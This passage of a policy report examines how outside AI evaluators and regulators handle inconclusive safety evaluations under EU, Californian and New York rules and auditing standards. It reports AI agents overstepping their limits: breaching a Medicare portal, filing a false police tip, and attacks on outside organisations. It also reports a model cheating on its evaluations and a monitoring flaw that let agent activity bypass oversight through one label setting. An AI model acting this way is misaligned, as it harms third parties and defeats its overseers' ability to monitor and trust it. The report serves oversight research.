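The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must have started its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is one of the few places where the Code deals directly with missing outside evidence, but the Code has no equivalent provision for an evaluator who starts work and cannot finish.

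### Access and time under the Code

Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. Depending on the risk and the method, access can extend to the model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include relevant training data and past test results. Evaluators should also have enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them.

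The Code gives 20 business days for most evaluations as an example, not a minimum. The binding requirement is to allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results competently, given the risk and the novelty of the method. A developer that allows ten days has not automatically broken the Code, but it would need a good reason why ten were enough.

If a result is inconclusive because the evaluator ran out of time, that is some evidence that the time was inadequate. But the chapter does not require the developer to extend the test, and it gives the evaluator no procedure for demanding an extension.

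The Code is more specific about evaluators who study a model after release. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. Developers also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

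They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. These protections appear in the measure on monitoring after release but not in the appendix on testing before release. An evaluator of an unreleased model may therefore have only its contract to rely on.

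### What the developer must do with uncertainty

Under the Code, an inconclusive result matters most when the developer decides whether to proceed with a model. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define risk levels in advance, most of them based on the model's capabilities, and then apply a safety margin. The margin must allow for the limits of the assessment, including the possibility that the tests did not bring out all of those capabilities.

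Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 50% or more on a test of biological skills is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. Its model scores 40%, but the outside evaluator had no time to fine-tune it and thinks fine-tuning could add 15 points. A developer that took this doubt seriously would treat the model as if it might score 55%. It would then have to add safeguards, restrict the release or get better evidence.

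The Code gives no numbers for either the level or the margin. The developer chooses both, and so decides how much weight to give the evaluator's doubt, at least until the AI Office reviews the decision. The Code's preamble recognises the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. This favours caution after an inconclusive test, but the preamble does not specify how much caution is needed.

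The AI Office learns about the decision from the Model Report, which the developer must supply by the time it puts the model on the market. The report has to justify accepting the risks and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. On outside evaluation, it must also cover:

- whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed
- what access and other resources the evaluators had
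- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, with the evaluators keeping control over publication
- why the developer chose those evaluators or, if it used none, how it met the conditions for an exception.

The Code lets the developer choose whether evaluators send the description of their access directly to the AI Office. This is the closest the Code comes to having evaluators report directly to the regulator. The description covers their working conditions, such as having only a week for the evaluation, but not their opinion of the risk.

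The AI Office may not learn that an outside test was too short to mean much until three weeks after a release. A developer acting in good faith can postpone the full Model Report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the justification and how the evaluators' input informed the decision, but it need not describe their access or attach their reports.

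After release, developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification. One example in the Code is a development that casts serious doubt on whether the tests reflect how the model behaves outside them. Good evidence that a model had recognised that it was being tested would seem to qualify. For their most capable models, developers must in any case provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

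### When the Code requires an incident report

The Code sets firmer deadlines for serious incidents. A signatory must send an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities when its model has led to one of the following kinds of harm, directly or indirectly:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
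| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines are in calendar days, and the developer can exceed them only in exceptional circumstances. The count starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If a developer learned on March 1 that one of its agents had broken into another company's network, its initial report would be due by March 6. It would then have to send an update at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides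 template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

An inconclusive evaluation triggers none of these deadlines, because no incident has occurred. Near misses do not trigger them either, but developers must include related near misses in their incident reports and consider them when reviewing their safety frameworks.

### What the AI Office can do itself

The AI Act gives the authorities powers they can use without waiting for a developer to report. An alert from the scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to the European Commission, may prompt them to act. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

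An evaluator with an inconclusive result will find it hard to show that a risk is "concrete" and "identifiable". An evaluator who had no access to a model's chain of thought, for example, can identify that gap in the evidence but may be unable to point to any particular danger. In that case, the panel can ask the Commission under Article 91 to demand information from the developer, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. The Commission can also demand documents on its own initiative to check compliance, and can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

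If the information is still insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert. So the regulator can test a model when documents leave it unclear whether the developer is complying.

Such an evaluation can involve much deeper access than most invited evaluators get. Under *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, the Commission can require access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must ensure that no technical constraints materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

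The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This does not automatically exclude an organisation that has recently tested models by invitation, but it could make some of the most experienced evaluators harder to appoint.

Article 93 lets the Commission request, where necessary and appropriate, that a developer comply with certain obligations, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request measures to mitigate a risk if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An outside evaluator's statement that it could not rule out a risk would probably not meet that standard on its own. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including an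 order keeping a model off the market. These measures require a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer appears to have broken the Act.

The table shows who has a duty under each EU provision, and what follows if an evaluation ends without an answer.

| Provision | Whom it binds | Effect of an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|
| Code: outside evaluation, access and time | Developer | No automatic extension or repeat |
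| Code: deciding whether risks are acceptable | Developer | A safety margin that reflects the uncertainty, and no release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| Code: Model Report | Developer | Disclosure of evaluators' access and available reports, and an update if the result seriously undermines the safety case |
| Code: serious incidents | Developer | None |
| Article 90: alerts | Neither (the panel may act) | None, unless the panel suspects a concrete risk |
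| Article 91: information | Developer, on request | May prompt a request |
| Article 92: evaluation | Developer, on request, and experts the Commission appoints | May justify an official evaluation |
| Article 93: measures | Developer | Probably none without further evidence |

An invited evaluator has no formal power to start this process. The Act's complaints channel is for downstream providers, companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. The AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool and one for whistleblowers, and an evaluator could use them to raise its concern if its confidentiality terms or whistleblower law allowed it.

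### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks and use its formal powers only if those talks are not enough.

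The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By October the Commission was also demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The incidents were the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external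 evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research model. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exclusion applies, the reporting rules could miss some of the most dangerous models at the stage when outsiders know least about them.

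The threshold for reporting is disputed too. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) examines a report that the Act may not have required. In another case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident called "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the rules, but acknowledged that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

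In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question is closely related to inconclusive results because it concerns the limits of what the companies can see.

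Uuk also describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They objected that the most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had made a related point in 2025, when they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Making the developer the single accountable party is of limited use if the regulator cannot check what the developer reports.

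### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

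Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights that results in death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

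New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to the Californian law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so until then only California's deadlines apply. After that, a large developer will in practice have to meet New York's deadline.

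| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Standard deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| Who must report | Developer | Developer |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

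Neither law requires an evaluator to report an incident, and an inconclusive evaluation does not trigger either law's reporting deadline. SB 53 does require the largest developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by disclosing that none were.

Two other provisions of SB 53 could matter to evaluators. Members of the public can use California's reporting system as well as developers, so an evaluator could report an incident, though not a gap in the evidence. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so the state should learn of any assessment that reached no conclusion, provided the developer describes it accurately.

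The European and American rules overlap enough for a developer to meet them with one set of procedures. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. But the rules define incidents differently. The Code's five-day reporting deadline covers a serious cyberattack that hurts nobody, but the same attack might not count as a critical safety incident under California law.

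### Two delays in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

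The other delay began in July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable, Fortune reported in October. Anthropic disclosed this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

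Both cases count against the claim that the developer is the best party to rely on for a warning. In Philadelphia, the company with the fullest access to the logs did not notice for weeks what its own model had done. In Australia, the government waited at least two months for OpenAI to tell it about a breach of a public system.

The two accounts are weaker evidence about evaluators. Neither describes an outside evaluator who knew about the incident and stayed silent, so requiring evaluators to report might have changed nothing. Anthropic's response also illustrates the argument from control, since only Anthropic could cut its evaluations off from the internet.

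Defenders of developer responsibility can reply that the solution is for developers to report faster. Legislators could shorten the deadlines, lower the thresholds and require developers to tell the victims as well as their own regulators. Developers have already shown some willingness to report voluntarily. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

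A shorter deadline would have helped in Australia if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September, but it would not have been enough alone. A European deadline applies to reports to European authorities, and California's narrow definition would probably not cover a breach with minor effects. Australia would have needed its own rule, or one requiring developers to notify whoever their agents had harmed.

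Shorter reporting deadlines help less when developers are slow to notice incidents, because the deadlines run from awareness or discovery. If a company takes 50 days to detect an incident and another 10 to report it, a 72-hour deadline would shorten the total from 60 days to 53. To shorten it much further, the company would have to monitor its agents more closely or let outsiders look at its logs. The Code already requires developers to keep track of information about serious incidents, and lawmakers could make that duty stricter without giving evaluators any role.

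Incident reporting begins only after something has gone wrong, so even a perfect system would come too late for an inconclusive evaluation. A comparable reform for these evaluations would require developers to tell a regulator, before release, about every outside test that ended without an answer and to explain why they were going ahead. In the EU, the Model Report comes close to this, but developers can submit the details of evaluators' access after the model is on sale. A stricter version could close that gap, but the developer could still be the only party with a duty to report. Unless the evaluator could also put its own account on record, the regulator would then hear about the evaluator's doubts only from the company that had decided to release the model despite them.

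## The view that evaluators must publish what they could not check

Another view holds that an evaluator must publish the limits of its testing and never let a restricted test pass for an unrestricted one. If it had only a week, never saw the model's chain of thought, or lost evidence to redaction, it must say so and explain which of its conclusions are weaker as a result. This view does not require an evaluator that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous to prove that it is or to go to a regulator.

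The argument for this duty is that when a developer announces that outside experts tested a model and found nothing alarming, readers assume, unless told otherwise, that the experts had a fair chance of finding something. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, readers could tell a pass in the shortened test from a pass in the thorough one only if the evaluators published how they had tested. An evaluator that leaves this out helps create a false impression, even if every sentence of its report is true.

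Publishing the limits of a test is also easier than warning a government of a danger, because a warning requires the evaluator to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and an inconclusive result doesn't settle that. To publish the limits, the evaluator only needs to know what it asked for, what it received and what it did. The duty therefore applies to every restricted test, and nobody has to decide how much doubt triggers it.

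The view is less useful when the evaluator never receives the model, because there is no result to qualify. This happened to UK AISI with Anthropic's model in September.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors lack evidence often enough to have standard ways of reporting the problem. The rules are in International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), which many countries have adopted. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are reliable and needs sufficient evidence to support it. A restriction that prevents the auditor from collecting that evidence is called a scope limitation.

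ISA 705 recognises three sources of such limitations. Events may put the evidence out of reach, as when a fire destroys the records. The timing of the work may prevent a check, as when the company appoints the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. Managers may withhold permission, for instance to ask customers what they owe. If the auditor can get equally good evidence in another way, there is no scope limitation to report. AI evaluators have met close equivalents of all three sources: a model that OpenAI had encrypted after an incident, a test that lasted one week, and a chain of thought that the developer withheld.

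When managers limit what an auditor can check, the auditor must first ask them to remove the limit. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee them, usually the board, and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If the auditor still can't get it, the outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter.

- If the possible errors are material, meaning large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, but stay within particular items, the auditor gives a **qualified opinion**. It states that the accounts are reliable "except for" the possible effects of the gap.
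- If the possible errors are material and also pervasive, meaning that they could run through the accounts as a whole, a qualified opinion would understate the problem. The auditor must then resign, where that is practicable and the law allows it, or else issue a **disclaimer of opinion**, which states that the auditor has no opinion on the accounts and explains why.

A disclaimer does not accuse the company of anything. An auditor who knows the accounts are seriously wrong issues an adverse opinion instead. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts may not approve one part of them in the same report, because readers might be reassured by that approval and overlook the disclaimer.

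Resignation could hide a problem if the auditor left quietly. In Britain, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 therefore requires a departing auditor to send the company a statement of its reasons, with exemptions for some routine departures from unlisted companies. If the statement raises matters that shareholders or creditors ought to know about, the company has 14 days to circulate it or ask a court to block it. A court can do so if the auditor is seeking needless publicity for something defamatory. If the auditor has not heard of a court application within 21 days, it has another seven days to send the statement to the public register of companies. A dispute that drives an auditor out should therefore become public in about four weeks. (Auditors of some companies must also report certain matters to regulators, which is a heavier duty.)

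Under another auditing standard, ISA 210, an auditor must not accept work as an audit if the managers' proposed terms would leave the auditor unable to give an opinion, unless the law requires the auditor to accept. The auditor may still do a smaller job under a different name, such as a "review", which involves less checking and reports only that nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. Many AI evaluations end with a similar sentence, but there is no agreed label to show readers how little checking may have been done.

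### One AI assessment in three forms

In its work on GPT-5.5, UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's fix for a universal jailbreak. The table illustrates these forms with wording that the institute might have used in three situations, though only the second is close to what happened.

| Form | Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified opinion | The institute tests everything in the final version except the one fix | "The final safeguards withstood our attacks, except that we could not test OpenAI's fix for a universal jailbreak we had found earlier." |
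| Disclaimer | The institute cannot properly test the final version | "We have no opinion on the final safeguards. We broke an earlier version in six hours. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, but we could not verify this." |
| Withdrawal with reasons | OpenAI refuses a request to test the final version, and the institute stops work | "We have ended this assessment because OpenAI refused to let us test the final version. Our earlier work is not evidence that the released model is safe." |

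None of these statements reveals a trade secret or how the jailbreak works. The first is far more favourable to OpenAI than the other two, so an evaluator would need a rule for choosing among them. Auditors ask whether a gap in their evidence could affect the accounts as a whole. AI evaluators could similarly ask whether the untested part of a model could change their answer about catastrophic risk. An unverified fix for a universal jailbreak probably could change that answer.

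Auditors' forms can also handle evidence that exists but is unusable. OpenAI gave METR good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but because the model cheated, METR's estimates of its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270. A qualified opinion would have been too weak. The honest form was a disclaimer on the time horizon, alongside a plain report that the model cheated. The statement of reasons matters here because readers should be able to distinguish a developer that withheld access from one that gave it.

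The comparison with auditing has limits. Auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, but there is no agreed standard for a safe model, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same gap is material. An auditor's disclaimer can also lead a regulator to reject the accounts, whereas no one is obliged to reject an AI model because its evaluator could not check something. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, generally does not accept a public company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion or qualified it because of a scope limitation.

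### What evaluators' own standards require

Evaluators still differ a good deal in what they disclose. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), attributes this to their different positions and interests. It proposes reporting principles for all evaluators, including developers that test their own models.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has gone further towards a common standard. Its AEF-1, from December 2025, sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. An evaluator can use it as a checklist and publish which conditions its contract met. Early users include METR, which used it for its Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

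In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions that an embedded evaluation must meet to be credible. The third deals with disclosure. It asks evaluators to be open about:

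- their methods and findings
- the nature of their access
- the broader terms of the evaluation.

Companies have to make this possible by limiting non-disclosure agreements and allowing evaluators to publish both findings and evidence. They may redact, but only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They should also let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from those of other evaluators or the company's staff. This would help when results are inconclusive, since a reader who saw only the company's confident summary would not know that the evaluators were less sure.

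The remaining conditions concern independence, the use of several evaluators, protection from retaliation, and the same level of access as the company's highly privileged employees. The letter is not binding, and its signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed. It also leaves open what an evaluator should do when a company offers less than the minimum. An evaluator could refuse the work, as an auditor would under ISA 210, or accept it and publish which conditions the company did not meet.

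### Levels of assurance

A list of an evaluator's restrictions is useful to specialists, but a minister or an investor may not know how much each restriction matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to summarise how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The three access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator may see.

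At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the company.

| Level | What it involves | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
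| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and broader checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice in January 2026, auditors running even the best outside tests at that time had to rely on the developer's account of important facts. Evaluators could warn readers of this in a few words with a label such as "AAL-1, no evidence of danger."

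Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the report, which would cover the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public could get a summary or a redacted version, while the board, the executives and in some cases regulators would get the full text. Each finding would be listed with the assumptions it depends on and would expire automatically when one no longer held, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An expiry condition would have suited METR's Frontier Risk Report, whose findings were about two months old when it appeared.

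Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if companies adopted the scheme. The levels are also incomplete as a warning, because they show how much an auditor could see but a high level does not guarantee a definite answer. An auditor with AAL-2 access might still be unable to tell whether a model was behaving well only because it recognised the test, so readers would need the auditor's opinion as well as the level.

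### The terms OpenAI agreed in November 2026

The embedded assessments at OpenAI are the first large trial of these ideas, and two of the four partners have published detailed disclosure terms.

Apollo Research is examining four claims: that training did not give OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. It plans one report on training and another on the other three claims. This division suits the kinds of opinion auditors give, because Apollo could confirm one claim, qualify its opinion on another and disclaim an opinion on a third. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising assessments around developers' safety claims, partly on the model of auditing in other industries. But a reader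 may remember the claim that Apollo confirmed and forget the one it could not assess, which is the same danger that leads auditors to ban partial approval.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, each report will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. If OpenAI declines to formally confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

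Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo could not publish the remark, but it could publish that OpenAI had declined to attest to a fact relevant to monitoring, and that Apollo therefore could not confirm the claim about internal use. Readers would then know not to treat the claim as verified. OpenAI would also have a reason to attest to harmless facts, because refusing would look worse. Apollo calls these permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

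Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce can ask for more access during the evaluation, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

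| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Limits it can disclose | Questions it could not assess, effects of redactions, attestations that OpenAI declined | Access it requested and did not get, and restrictions that meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| What OpenAI can ask it to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
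| What it cannot publish | Information from employees that OpenAI has not attested and Apollo cannot establish independently | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Both contracts allow broader redactions than the Forum's letter does. "Other non-public information" could cover almost anything inside a company, whereas the letter would allow redactions only to protect a few specific interests and only for a fixed period. But both evaluators may tell readers when a redaction weakens a conclusion, which is the minimum the publication view requires.

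METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model from that run and read the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's arrangement is therefore the least useful of the four for telling the public what outsiders could not check.

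### Criticism of the terms, and OpenAI's replies

On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but concluded that it does not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier promise.

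Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made more specific complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the evaluators' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

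OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

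OpenAI is right that the field lacks settled standards, although AEF-1 and the Forum's letter both existed by then. Its reply does not address the gap between what Altman promised and what the contracts provide. Under the publication view, though, weak access is tolerable as long as readers know about it. Apollo Research called its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and Transluce published its terms on November 13, weeks before its staff were due to start. Both resemble the auditor who accepts a limited job but does not call it an audit.

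A sharper dispute followed in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

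The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI meant to start with limited access and Apollo feared the access would stay limited. If it did, Apollo could assess at most part of its first claim, about training, and would have little basis for an opinion on the other three. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers also thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

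### Whether publication comes in time and reaches anyone

The main objection to relying on publication is that it may come too late, or reach nobody who can act. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI could train and use several new models before the final report appears. Members of the public who read the report cannot postpone a release. When it became public that UK AISI had been unable to check the final version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI released the model anyway. Even definite warnings often produce no visible response. The Belfer Center study could document a response to only 25 of 179 findings of significant risk. A statement that an evaluator does not know seems even less likely to produce one. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

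The delay is partly avoidable. A full report takes time because the evaluator has to analyse evidence and the developer has to review the text for secrets. A statement of scope needs no findings or evidence. If its contract allowed, an evaluator could publish two sentences on the day of a release, saying how long it tested the model and what access it requested but did not receive. Readers would then have the warning when they most needed it, and the details could follow.

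Defenders of publication also answer that it puts pressure on developers without breaching confidentiality. The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI partly supports them. Within three weeks of the programme's announcement, a complaint about scope had reached the press and a senior executive had answered it publicly, and Apollo had not needed to reveal anything it had seen in OpenAI's files. But by December 5 there was no report that OpenAI had widened access. Chen's reply also suggests that a developer may treat such a notice as a negotiating tactic, which could damage the relationship that the rest of the work depends on.

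The Hugging Face investigation provides better evidence. OpenAI supplied many more transcripts after a draft noted the gap in the data. The draft was private, but the final report would be public, so OpenAI could expect the gap to be disclosed. It may have responded to the request, the prospect of publicity, or both. The threat of publishing a limitation can work before publication, while the developer still has time to fix the problem.

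If every evaluation ends with the same paragraph about limited time and access, readers may learn to skip it. Auditors reduce this problem by putting the opinion at the start of the report and using standard forms, so that an unusual opinion stands out. AI evaluators could do the same, but they would have to be willing to give an unqualified opinion when the evidence was good enough.

While outside evaluation remains voluntary, publication also gives developers a reason to avoid it. A developer that gives an evaluator partial access risks a public disclaimer, which it could avoid by inviting nobody. Large companies usually cannot avoid a bad audit opinion this way because the law requires them to have an audit. The duty to publish would therefore work best alongside a duty to be evaluated, such as the one the EU Code places on its signatories. Where no such duty exists, evaluators or journalists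 would need to list the models that no outsider had tested.

Evaluators cannot publish some of their doubts under the current contracts. If Transluce could not rule out dangerous behaviour in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, its public report would omit that result. Only the unredacted version, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would include it.

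## The view that unresolved concerns should go to the board, then to government

Publication mostly reaches people who cannot stop a release, and some contracts keep an evaluator's doubts out of its public report. Another view is that an evaluator with an unresolved concern should take it to someone with the authority to act. The evaluator would start with a senior manager, then go to the company's board and, if the board failed to deal with the problem, tell a government.

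A private warning can contain evidence that a public report cannot. Directors can read the transcripts behind a finding, see what a redaction removed and order the company to supply whatever the evaluator lacked. Financial auditors also escalate from managers to the board.

### Four ways to handle a serious concern

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, compares four ways for evaluators who work inside a developer to report their findings. In all four, the evaluator reports first to the developer. They differ in what happens if a concern is serious or the developer does not resolve it.

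The simplest arrangement has no formal procedure. The developer handles the findings through its usual decision-making, and it is easier for it to volunteer for evaluation because it doesn't have to do anything extra. But the findings may never reach senior decision makers, and an evaluator who thinks the response is inadequate has no agreed way to escalate the concern.

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, appears to have worked this way. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one case, the system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing the one setting that altered the label let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR called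 this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

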